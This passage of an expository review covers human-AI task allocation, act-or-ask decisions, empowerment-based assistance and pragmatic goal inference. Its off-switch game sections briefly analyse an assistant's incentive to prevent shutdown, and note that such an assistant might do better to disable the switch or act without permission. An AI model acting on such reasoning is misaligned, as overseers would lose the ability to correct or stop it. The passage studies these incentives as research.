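The robot must also detect what the human has chosen. The system tracks the hand and the pieces with a camera and measures how much information their positions share, which shows when the hand is moving a piece. It also tracks the entropy, or unpredictability, of the distance between that piece and its destination. When the distance settles, the entropy falls, which suggests that the human is putting the piece down. The system then compares the piece's position with a correct example. If the piece is misplaced, the job gets a factor of 0.001,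 which makes fixing it urgent. In a pilot with one expert user, the robot detected a misplaced foot on a human-shaped puzzle and moved it.

In the main experiment, 14 participants each did a 14-piece puzzle twice, once with free choice and spoken requests, and once with the system assigning jobs to both the participant and the robot. The camera system was too slow to follow so many objects, so an experimenter recorded the participants' activity by hand. The results are therefore evidence about the allocation method, but not much evidence about entropy monitoring. Participants finished sooner, waited less and felt less frustrated with free choice, and 12 of the 14 preferred it. The one person who preferred assigned jobs trusted the robot to have a good strategy.

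Some of the time saved probably came from people doing a larger share of the work. People who chose freely placed 8.7 pieces on average, whereas the assigning system always gave each party seven. An optimiser that could give the human more than seven pieces might have closed part of the speed gap. Because participants got free choice and spoken requests together, the experiment also can't show how much each feature helped.

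### When a language model hands over the move

In the robot studies, designers decided how to use information about the human to divide the work. A general-purpose language model has to work this out itself. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a small maze with two characters, one controlled by a model and the other by a human. The team succeeded if either character reached the exit within ten turns, and the aim was to use as few turns as possible. Only one character could move per turn. Each turn, the model could move its own character or give the human the move, with or without suggesting a direction.

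The model was given a map of the whole maze, while the human saw only the area around their character. The researchers varied the starting positions so that the model's character was two steps closer to the exit, the human's was two steps closer, or both were equally close. They didn't tell the model who was closer, but it could work this out from the map. They also tested each model alone. The human players were four of the paper's authors, who played 120 games each.

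| Model | Mazes solved alone | Human gets first move: model closer | Human gets first move: equally close | Human gets first move: human closer | Team success: human closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% | 45% |

The three models that could solve the mazes alone usually gave the human the first move when the human was closer, and almost never when the human wasn't. Qwen wrongly took the first move itself in 17.5% of the games where the human was closer, but its team still averaged 5.18 turns in those games, only slightly more than the 5 turns the shortest route took.

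Command R, the weak model, gave the human the first move more often when the human and the model were equally close than when the human had the shorter route. Averaged over the three starting positions, it gave the human 42.5% of first moves, compared with about 28% for each of the other models. Judging collaboration by how often a model involves the human would rank Command R highest, although it was the worst at choosing when to do so.

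No model gave the human the first move without suggesting a direction. Suggesting one makes sense if the model can read the map, since the human can't see the whole route. But fewer than half of the directions Command R proposed led towards the exit. A weak assistant may therefore need to let the human choose the direction as well as make the move, which Command R almost never did.

Four models are too few to show that greater ability causes better allocation. The players also knew what the experiment was about, and a maze makes it unusually easy to see who is better placed. In most work the assistant would have to estimate the human's advantage, which is much harder than counting steps on a map. The instructions also didn't account for the human's effort or any wish they might have to take part.

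### Speed, practice and work that people value

The analysis so far treats human effort as something to minimize, but people enjoy some work and need to practise other work. In the three-job example, this means w is negative. If the benefit of a minute of human work is smaller than the harm of a minute of delay, the assistant should take only B. The human then does A and C, and the task still ends after 6 minutes. If the benefit is larger, the human should do everything, which takes 12 minutes.

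Usually, though, the benefit depends on the job. Suppose the human needs practice at B. They are slow at it, so an optimiser that minimises finishing time gives B to the assistant, and will keep doing so as long as the human stays slow. The fastest division that leaves B to the human takes 8 minutes, with the assistant doing C. Leaving effort aside, the practice is worthwhile if its benefit outweighs the 2-minute delay. A system that optimises only today's finishing time can't make that comparison, because the benefit comes later.

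The 1951 Fitts report warned that pilots who rely on an autopilot may lose some of their skill at flying by hand. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, describes how individually reasonable decisions to delegate can add up to a loss of skill. It proposes bringing back the practice that delegation removed.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this process mathematically. A person gives a share q of their tasks to an AI, gets better through the tasks they keep, and forgets through disuse. If q stays fixed, their skill settles at

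(1 − q) / (1 − q + kq),

where 1 is full skill and k sets how strongly disuse erodes skill compared with how strongly practice builds it. With k = 2, delegating a fifth of the tasks leaves the person with two-thirds of full skill, and delegating half leaves them with one-third.

The outcome is more extreme if people delegate more whenever the AI does better than they do. They then end up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and complete delegation, and a small difference at the start can decide which. With a better AI, more starting points lead to complete delegation. Huang and Vishnoi use the model to show what kinds of outcome are possible, not to forecast how real people would behave.

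The model also gives an argument for speed. Once people delegate everything, the quality of the work depends only on the AI, and the loss is (1 − the AI's skill)². This is 0.25 for an AI with a skill of 0.5 and 0.01 for one with a skill of 0.9, so people losing a skill does less harm to the work as AI improves. The remaining reasons to practise are that people may have to check the AI or take over when it fails, or may want to be able to do the job themselves. These reasons are much stronger for a trainee doctor than for someone who has no wish to format spreadsheets.

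*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes systems that track learners' progress and give them tasks at the edge of their ability. In the three-job example, that could mean leaving B to the human on a quiet day and giving it to the assistant when there is a deadline.

Designers shouldn't assume that people always want to do the work themselves. In the experiment by Mol and colleagues, the robot was fastest when it did both the positioning and the pressing, while the human watched for errors. People felt they had little autonomy in this role and weren't very useful, yet accepted it about as readily as doing everything by hand. They liked it even better when they positioned the tool and the robot pressed. But each person tried each arrangement only briefly, and supervising a robot all day could be much less pleasant.

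Sometimes the assistant can leave the choice to the human without slowing anything down. In the three-job example, it can start on B while the human starts on C. The human then has 3 minutes to say whether they want A, and the task ends after 6 minutes either way.

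## When to act, wait, ask or defer

Even when a job clearly belongs to the assistant, the assistant still has to judge whether the human wants it done now. Suppose an assistant with access to someone's email sees a draft that looks finished. It can send the draft, leave it alone, or ask. Sending it gains 10 if the human wants it sent and loses 30 if they are still working on it. Asking loses 2 because it interrupts them, and doing nothing gains 0.

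Let q be the probability that the human wants the draft sent. Sending it has an expected value of 10q − 30(1 − q), or 40q − 30. If the human always answers correctly, asking has an expected value of 10q − 2, because the assistant then sends the draft only when the human wants it sent. Asking is better than doing nothing when q is above 0.2, and sending is better than asking when q is above 28/30, or about 0.93, so the assistant should ask when q is between those two values.

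If the assistant couldn't ask, it should send the draft whenever q is above 0.75. Asking helps most when q is exactly 0.75, because sending and doing nothing both have an expected value of 0 there, while asking has an expected value of 5.5.

### What moves the thresholds

Each row of this table changes one thing about the example:

| Change | Ask when q is above | Act when q is above |
|---|---|---|
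| None | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| The human can undo a wrong step, so it loses 5 instead of 30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Waiting for an answer cuts the gain from 10 to 6 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Doing nothing loses 10 if the human wanted the step | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| The question costs 5 because the human is concentrating | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| The human gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | 0.42 | 0.89 |

An email program that holds each message for a minute makes errors easier to undo, so the assistant can send drafts it is less sure about. If a wrong step loses 2.5 or less, the assistant should never ask, because a mistake is hardly worse than a question.

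Delay can move the lower threshold, between doing nothing and asking, in either direction. If the email loses value while the assistant waits for a reply, asking becomes less attractive relative to both sending it and doing nothing. But if missing a deadline does harm, doing nothing becomes worse, and the assistant should ask even when it thinks the human probably doesn't want the email sent.

If the human sometimes answers wrongly, the range of q in which asking is the best option shrinks at both ends. With a 10% error rate, asking has an expected value of 9q − 3(1 − q) − 2, because the assistant fails to send some drafts that were ready and sends some that weren't. If the human is wrong more than about 37% of the time, asking is never the best option.

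### Mixed initiative

Researchers call an interface mixed-initiative if either the person or the software can start the next step. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. LookOut read each message a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was in the middle range, LookOut asked the user, and if it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct. Users could set the two thresholds that separated these ranges.

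Horvitz explained how the thresholds should depend on the user's situation. Someone who is deep in another task loses more from an unwanted action, so the software should require a higher probability before it acts. The required probability can be lower on a large screen, because an unwanted calendar window covers less of what the user is looking at. It should also be lower when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm.

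LookOut also made wrong guesses less disruptive. If it couldn't identify which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week. If the user ignored a question, the question disappeared after a time that depended on how likely they were to want help. If LookOut wrongly did nothing, the user could start it with one click. It delayed its offers to give people time to read, because users took longer to turn to the calendar after longer messages. The paper includes reading times from several users, but no test of whether LookOut saved them any work.

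### Waiting for evidence, and waiting for each other

An assistant can also learn by watching for a while before it decides. Suppose q is 0.5 for the email draft, so asking now earns 3. Someone who wants the draft to go out has a 95% chance of closing it within a minute, while someone who is still working on it has a 5% chance. If the human closes the draft, q rises to 0.95 and the assistant should send it, which earns 8 on average. If the human leaves it open, q falls to 0.05 and the assistant should do nothing. The two cases are equally likely, so waiting earns 4 on average, which is better than asking if the delay reduces this by less than 1.

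Weaker evidence may not justify a delay. If the probabilities were 80% and 20%, the assistant would still have to ask if it saw the human close the draft, and it would earn 6. If the draft stayed open, it would earn 0. The average is 3, the same as asking straight away.

Waiting fails if the human is waiting too. Suppose the human has finished and leaves the draft open because they expect the assistant to send it. The assistant takes the open draft as a sign that the human is still working, and q falls to 0.05, then to about 0.003 after a second minute. The longer the human waits, the surer the assistant becomes that it should not act. This happens because the assistant's model of the human is wrong. The assistant assumes that people close the draft when they finish, and doesn't allow for people who leave it open because they expect help.

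*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) reports a related stall. A simulated human tried to reach a goal square on a grid, and an assistant could move blocks that were too heavy for the human. The assistant had to infer the goal from the human's moves. Sometimes it guessed wrong and put a block on the goal. The human then stopped beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and the pair stayed stuck until time ran out at 1,000 steps. When the human started in the centre with blocks on all four sides, and the assistant treated every square as a possible goal, the human reached the goal in only half the trials. When the assistant had to choose between two goals, one of them correct, the human always succeeded.

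One safeguard is a time limit after which the assistant asks, whatever it believes about q. In the email example, asking loses 2 if the human is still working and gains 8 if they are waiting, so the limit helps on average if the human is waiting in more than a fifth of the long silences.

### The off-switch game

A similar calculation applies when the human might respond by turning the assistant off. An assistant that values only finishing its task has a reason to prevent this, since it can't finish if it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an assistant would have a reason to leave the switch working.

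"The Off-Switch Game" models an assistant considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant can act at once without asking the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or defer. If it defers, it announces the action, and the human either allows the action or switches the assistant off.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Deferring therefore keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0. Compared with the better of the other two options, it gains

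Δ = min{ P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] }.

The first term is the benefit the assistant would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. For the email draft with q = 0.9, these are 9 and 3. Deferring yields 9 on average and sending the draft at once yields 6, so deferring gains 3. The gain is positive whenever the assistant thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, even if it is 99% sure the action is good.

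This result depends on the human's choice carrying information about U. If the human pressed the switch at random, deferring would never beat the better of the other two options. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it already knows what to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

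In the email example, if q is 0.9, deferring is better than sending as long as the human decides wrongly less than 25% of the time. If q is 0.99, that limit falls to about 3%. A completely certain assistant gains nothing by deferring, and it loses something if the human ever makes a mistake. The incentive to defer therefore shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

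In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making the assistant more uncertain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

In the model, the assistant also has no source of information about U except the human's decision. If it could learn U another way, it might do better to disable the switch, learn U, and then decide for itself. Deferring also carries no penalty in the model, whereas in the email example a penalty of 2 was enough to make acting better once q passed 0.93. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to tasks with many states, where the assistant has to learn when each is appropriate.

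### When each side has private information

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, studies what happens when the human and the assistant each know something the other doesn't. In its main example, a human wants to delete some files, and the assistant writes code to do it. Only the human knows which operating system version the computer has, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations of computer version and code version are equally likely, and not running the code gives a payoff of 0.

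| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code but can't explain what kind of code it is. A human with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code would earn −1 on average. A human with version 2.0 should agree, because it would earn 2. The pair then earns 1 on average, but would earn 1.75 if the assistant ran code for version 1.0 without asking and asked only about code for version 2.0. So even with a shared payoff and a rational human, the best plan can include acting without permission.

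If the assistant could tell the human what kind of code it had written, the human could choose correctly every time, and the average payoff would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. Partial improvements in information or communication have less predictable effects. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best assistant always asks if the human sees only the first digit. If the human sees the full version number, the best average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the best assistant runs one kind of code without asking. Letting the assistant send a few more messages can also make it defer less.

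The payoff went up in each of these cases, so less deference isn't necessarily bad. It becomes a problem if the payoff leaves out something the human cares about, because the human then has fewer chances to step in.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models a setting where the human and the AI each have private information and asking reduces the payoff. In one example, a warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf, and its sensors have detected damage to the shelf that the operator can't see. Grabbing the item is worth −840 if the shelf is damaged and 430 if it is sound. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, which makes the grab worth 49 on average, so they would let the robot continue.

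Asking a question lowers the payoff by 100. If the operator doesn't take the question as a warning, it changes nothing, so the robot does better to grab the item without asking. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found damage, the operator will respond by stopping the robot, which avoids a loss of 840. When the robot is unsure whether this operator minds the damage, asking is still worthwhile if the chance that they do is above 100/840, or about 12%. The operator's initial estimate of the risk no longer matters, because they learn of the damage from the question.

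This is another coordination problem, because the robot has no reason to ask if the operator ignores questions, and the operator has no reason to start treating questions as warnings if the robot never asks. Tong suggests keeping questions rare enough to be informative. If the robot asked before every grab, the operator couldn't tell from its questions which shelves were damaged.

### Keeping the human's options open

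The methods described so far require the assistant to have some belief about what the human wants. Other researchers have tried to avoid this by having the assistant increase the human's empowerment, a measure of how much the human's actions can affect the future. In simple settings, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states that a person can reach. Someone who can reach four rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment, and if the assistant unlocks four more rooms, they have 3 bits. Unlocking a second door to a room they can already reach doesn't increase their empowerment, because it gives them no new states to reach.

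This approach solved the stall on the grid because moving an adjacent block away increased the human's empowerment whether or not the goal was underneath. In the trials by Du and colleagues where the human started surrounded, an empowerment-maximising assistant always got them to the goal, but they needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the assistant inferred the goal from a short list that contained it. Inferring the goal is therefore better when the assistant has a good list of possible goals, and maximising empowerment is more useful otherwise.

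Du and colleagues also tested the idea with 20 people who had to land a simulated spacecraft in a game. A software copilot could change their controls but couldn't see the landing site. Adding a rough measure of empowerment to the copilot's reward raised the success rate from 17% to 33%, mainly because the copilot kept the craft steady. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered instead of landing, because hovering keeps many landing sites within reach.

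*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) developed a version that works in more complex environments. Its "effective empowerment" measures how much the human's actual choices affect what happens later, rather than considering everything the human could do. The assistant learns to predict future states with and without knowing the human's latest action, and its reward is higher when knowing the action improves the prediction.

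They tested the method in three kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked, with a simulated human as the partner. The table shows the average scores:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

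The new method did best in all three. But the assistant that inferred the reward did no better than one acting at random in Coordination Ring and much worse in Cramped Room, so beating it doesn't show that reward inference is a poor approach in general. In one run, the new assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was nearly full. This followed the human's lead but may not have been the fastest way to make soup.

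Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees the human a minimum level of reward on average. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world, but real goals are much more concentrated. People care whether a room is clean, but not about the position of every speck of dust.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that maximising standard empowerment can lead an assistant to prevent a human from achieving anything they want. In its example, the human has four possible goals and three steps in which to reach one. The assistant can make the goals reachable, or it can block them and let the human operate a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. With the board, the human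 can flip one switch or none at each step, which allows 8³ = 512 different histories, or 9 bits. With the goals reachable, the human can reach one of the four at any of the three steps, or none at all, which allows 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. The assistant therefore blocks the goals and provides the board.

Measuring the human's actual influence should avoid this mistake, because someone pursuing one of the four goals has no reason to touch the switches. But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also examine how much the outcome reveals about the human's goal, and this measure has a different flaw. With two possible goals, it gives the same score to an interface that delivers the right outcome 90% of the time and to one that swaps the outcomes, so that the human never gets what they want. They conclude that a guarantee has to start from how likely the human is to achieve each goal if they pursue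 it. This again requires a list of possible goals, although the assistant doesn't have to work out which one the human has.

Keeping options open can also conflict with what someone wants. Myers and colleagues point out that having a child limits where a family can go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage people from having children. Other people may lose out too. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, found that helping one user reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of their randomly generated grid environments, depending heavily on the assistant's objective and abilities. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) adds that the standard measure doesn't account for the limits of human reasoning, so it counts options a person might never work out how to use.

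### Stopping where the human has a decision to make

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to programming assistants that suggest the next piece of code. These assistants often write too much, so a programmer may accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part where the assistant guessed wrong. Ellis and colleagues trained assistants to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

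The Empower method cuts an existing program at a random point and has a language model estimate the probability of each piece of text that follows. It multiplies these probabilities and keeps the longest continuation whose product stays above a threshold, which was about 0.8 in the simulations. The assistant then learns, without ratings from people, to produce that continuation and stop. If the next four pieces had probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.6, the product would be 0.94 after three pieces and 0.56 after four, so the assistant would learn to stop after the third.

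The researchers tested Empower on 554 programming problems, with a language model simulating the human programmer. When the assistant was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the simulated programmer solved more than twice as many problems with Empower as with the best alternative. In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use the Empower assistant than an untrained model limited to short suggestions. Participants accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions (8.1% against 6.2%) and deleted less of the text they had accepted. Empower interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, and its suggestions were about half as long.

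These results show that people preferred a more restrained assistant, but not that they solved more problems with it. The study didn't compare this assistant with one that asks questions, and all the tasks were competition problems, which differ from most everyday programming.

People in the study used a version with a much looser threshold, about 6%, which had done well in a pilot. That fits the act-or-ask calculation, because a programmer can easily ignore a bad suggestion, so frequent mistakes do little harm. The method avoids inferring the programmer's overall goal, but it still depends on a human model. The language model's probabilities determine which text counts as predictable, and a programmer with unusual habits may see a choice where the model gives only one continuation a high probability.

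## How the human's actions signal the goal

An assistant can better judge when to act if the human's actions reveal more about the goal. Anything a person does in front of an assistant changes both the world and what the assistant believes. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) describes a father who ties his daughter's shoes both to get them tied and to teach her how. If he ties them slowly, with exaggerated movements, she learns more but waits longer.

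A pedagogic action is one that a human chooses partly to inform the assistant. Some of these actions are also the most efficient way to do the job, while others slow the human's progress.

### When teaching is worth some lost reward

In the office-supplies game from the first section, the human makes two items, then the assistant sees them and makes its large batch. Suppose θ, the value of a paperclip, is 0.49, so a staple is worth 0.51.

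A human who ignored the assistant would make two staples whenever θ was below 0.5. An assistant that expects this will infer from two staples that θ is anywhere between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and will make 90 staples. If the human makes one of each, the assistant will infer that θ is about 0.5 and make the mixed batch.

| Human makes | Value of the human's items | Assistant makes | Value of the assistant's items | Total |
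|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.1 on the assistant's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this game to prove that when an assistant expects the human to act as would be optimal in isolation, doing so is not always the human's best response. Here the human does best by making one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Teaching the assistant this way raises the average total across all values of θ only from 69 to about 69.3, because for most values the efficient action is already a good enough signal.

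Teaching can matter more in larger tasks. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to act alone from a random position. A human who went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there taught the robot little about the rest of the grid, while one who visited both rewarding areas taught it much more. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot lost less reward after the teaching demonstrations than after the direct ones. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the human to be fairly efficient but not perfect, because many different reward functions lead to the same perfect path.

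### How people act when they are teaching

Real people also change their behaviour when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had 59 people move around a grid with three possible goals. The researchers told some to reach a particular goal and the others to show a partner which goal was right. Arriving at the goal reveals it anyway, but people in the showing group still preferred routes that ruled out the other goals early. They took such a route in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for the group that only had to reach the goal.

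In a second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, where some colours took away points and others were safe. People only doing the task took efficient routes. Those demonstrating it walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used plain white ones, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. A standard learning algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching, learned the rewards better from these roundabout paths.

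Observers can often tell when someone is trying to communicate. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* (Royka, Chen and colleagues, 2022), people watched a moving point that represented someone walking. They judged a path to be more communicative if it repeated itself or was unlikely for someone with an ordinary goal. Adding borders that explained the same paths lowered the average rating from 4.64 to 2.99 out of 7. *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* found a related effect in word learning, where listeners stopped reading extra meaning into a speaker's choice when the gestures before it were not part of an intentional act of communication.

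### Literal and pragmatic inference

An assistant can interpret a human's action in two ways. In literal inference, it assumes the human acted as if working alone, while in pragmatic inference, it assumes the human chose the action with the assistant in mind. People make pragmatic inferences about language all the time. If a flatmate says they ate some of the soup, you assume that some is left, because otherwise they would have said "all of it".

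Lazarski and Fisac show how much the choice can matter in a block-building task. A human and an assistant have stacked two blocks, and each will now add one more, with the human going first. The human wants one of two shapes. The wide shape needs both new blocks beside the stack, and the tall shape needs one beside it and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block loses 1, which gives these shared rewards:

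| | Wide shape: assistant builds beside | Wide shape: assistant builds on top | Tall shape: assistant builds beside | Tall shape: assistant builds on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human builds beside | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Human builds on top | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the human wants the wide shape, but the assistant starts with a belief of only 0.2 in it.

The analysis begins with a human who works alone. If they want the wide shape, they have to build beside the stack. If they want the tall shape, they can place the two remaining blocks in either order, so they build beside the stack half the time and on top of it half the time.

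A literal assistant expects this behaviour. When it sees the human build beside the stack, its belief in the wide shape rises to

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ½) = 0.4/1.2 = 1/3.

For a starting belief b, the result is 2b/(1 + b). When the result is 1/3, building on top earns 4/3 on average and building beside earns 2/3, so the assistant builds on top and completes the tall shape. If the human builds on top instead, the assistant becomes certain that they want the tall shape and builds beside to complete it. The human therefore can't get the wide shape whatever they do. This happens whenever the starting belief is below 1/3. Lazarski and Fisac call the limit on the assistant's belief an inference ceiling, because the belief can't go higher even if the assistant assumes the human is perfectly rational.

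Next, imagine a human who anticipates the literal assistant. In the model, this imagined assistant sometimes slips, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). With β = 1, it builds beside 34% of the time after the human builds beside, and on top 12% of the time after the human builds on top. The human can therefore expect these rewards:

| | Human builds beside | Human builds on top |
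|---|---|---|
| Human wants the wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Human wants the tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

For someone who wants the tall shape, building on top becomes the better of the two actions because it makes the goal obvious, so the assistant is less likely to make a mistake. Each shape now has its own best first action.

A pragmatic assistant expects the human to reason this way. If the human is fully rational, building beside can only mean the wide shape, so the assistant also builds beside and the pair earns 2. With a less consistent human, the signal is weaker. Keeping the imagined assistant at β = 1, the pragmatic assistant's belief in the wide shape after seeing the human build beside is as follows:

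| β of the human | Belief in the wide shape |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

The result also depends on how often the imagined assistant slips. If its β is 10 instead of 1, it almost never slips, and choosing the right signal gains the human only about 0.0025. The human's β would then have to be about 1,700 for the pragmatic assistant's belief to reach 95%. Lazarski and Fisac show that the β required of the human grows exponentially as the imagined assistant becomes more reliable. Nobody notices a difference of 0.0025, so real people would probably have to find the signal without relying on this calculation.

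A human can signal a goal even by doing nothing. In a simulated kitchen built by Fisac and colleagues, the human wants soup but the assistant initially expects salad. The human waits instead of adding spinach, which the salad needs and the soup must not contain. A pragmatic assistant infers that the human wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. A literal assistant that sees the same actions still gets the recipe wrong.

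With four possible recipes, Fisac and colleagues compared a teaching human and a pragmatic assistant with a human who ignored the assistant's beliefs and a literal assistant:

| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal pair succeeds | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pragmatic pair succeeds | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

These simulated humans behaved exactly as each assistant expected. A real cook might wait because the phone rang, and a pragmatic assistant could wrongly infer that the cook wants soup.

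### When one round of reasoning is enough

The pragmatic assistant expects a human who anticipates a literal assistant, but the human could also anticipate the pragmatic assistant, and so on without end. Lazarski and Fisac prove that the reasoning can stop after one round if the game meets two conditions. Each goal must have a signalling action that the anticipating human would choose only for that goal. Signalling must also leave the pair able to get as much reward as if the assistant had known the goal from the start.

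The proof is that a fully rational human's signal identifies the goal, so the assistant can then do what it would have done with full knowledge. Signalling doesn't reduce their reward, so the pair earns as much as any two policies could, and their policies are therefore also in equilibrium.

When the conditions hold, finding the answer takes little computation. The work grows with the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of AI actions. With 30 recipes and four actions each, there are 480 combinations. The single planner described earlier had more than 10¹⁸ rules to choose from at each step.

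The block example would fail the first condition if the human might also want a tower, with both new blocks on top. There would then be three shapes but only two first actions, so at least two shapes would share a first action, and the assistant would sometimes still be unsure of the goal after seeing it. Lazarski and Fisac leave to future work such cases, where the human may need several steps to signal the goal.

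The office-supplies game fails the second condition. At θ = 0.49, the pair earns 51 by teaching, but would earn 51.02 if the assistant already knew θ. Teaching may still be the best policy available, but this proof can't establish that. *Learning to Coordinate without Communication under Incomplete Information* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) simulates a maze game in which signalling also reduces efficiency. One player detours from the shortest path to show a helper which move it needs. Once the helper had learned to read the detours, the pair's success rate was within 4% to 7% of the rate with direct communication, but the pair took more steps.

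### Focal points

Several codes can work equally well. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. The red button could mean the red object and the blue button the blue object, or the other way round. Either code works if both parties expect it.

People who can't talk beforehand often coordinate by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone involved. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't talk beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. A library would have worked just as well if both people had chosen it, but fewer people would have expected the stranger to go there.

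The block example needs something similar, because the fully rational versions of the literal assistant and the human who works alone are already in equilibrium. If people want the wide shape 20% of the time, this pair earns 1.6 on average, since it always builds the tall one. Signalling wouldn't help the human, because the assistant would build the tall shape anyway. Nor would it help the assistant to treat building beside as a signal for the wide shape, because half the people who want the tall shape also start that way. Both have to change to earn the teaching pair's average of 2.

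Lazarski and Fisac suggest that the focal point here is how someone would act when working alone, which both parties can picture without having agreed on anything. Someone working alone who wants the wide shape always builds beside, while someone who wants the tall one does so only half the time. Both parties therefore have a reason to treat building beside as the signal for the wide shape, and the difference becomes sharper as they anticipate each other.

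How people act alone can't show what the buttons mean, because someone working alone has no reason to press either one. The matching colours would have to serve as the focal point instead. The method also requires an accurate model of how people work alone. If most builders habitually put the top block on first, or save it until last, the assistant should start from that habit rather than a 50–50 split.

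### What happens when people are not teaching

An assistant that reads too much into an action can do more harm than one that reads too little. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with an assistant that has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. It knows the pavement is always allowed, and initially puts the chance that the grass is allowed at 50%. It then sees a person take the pavement.

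If the grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching takes either route equally often, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass. A literal assistant, which assumes the person isn't teaching, therefore lowers its probability for "the grass is allowed" to 1/3 when it sees the person take the pavement. A pragmatic assistant, which assumes the person is teaching, lowers it to 0, and will be certain of something false if the grass is allowed and the person just preferred the pavement.

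Milli and Dragan prove that the four possible pairings always rank in the same order, although ties are possible. The block example, with a correct starting belief of 0.2 in the wide shape, gives these average rewards:

| Pairing | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Teaching human, pragmatic assistant | 2.0 |
| Teaching human, literal assistant | 1.6 |
| Non-teaching human, literal assistant | 1.6 |
| Non-teaching human, pragmatic assistant | 1.2 |

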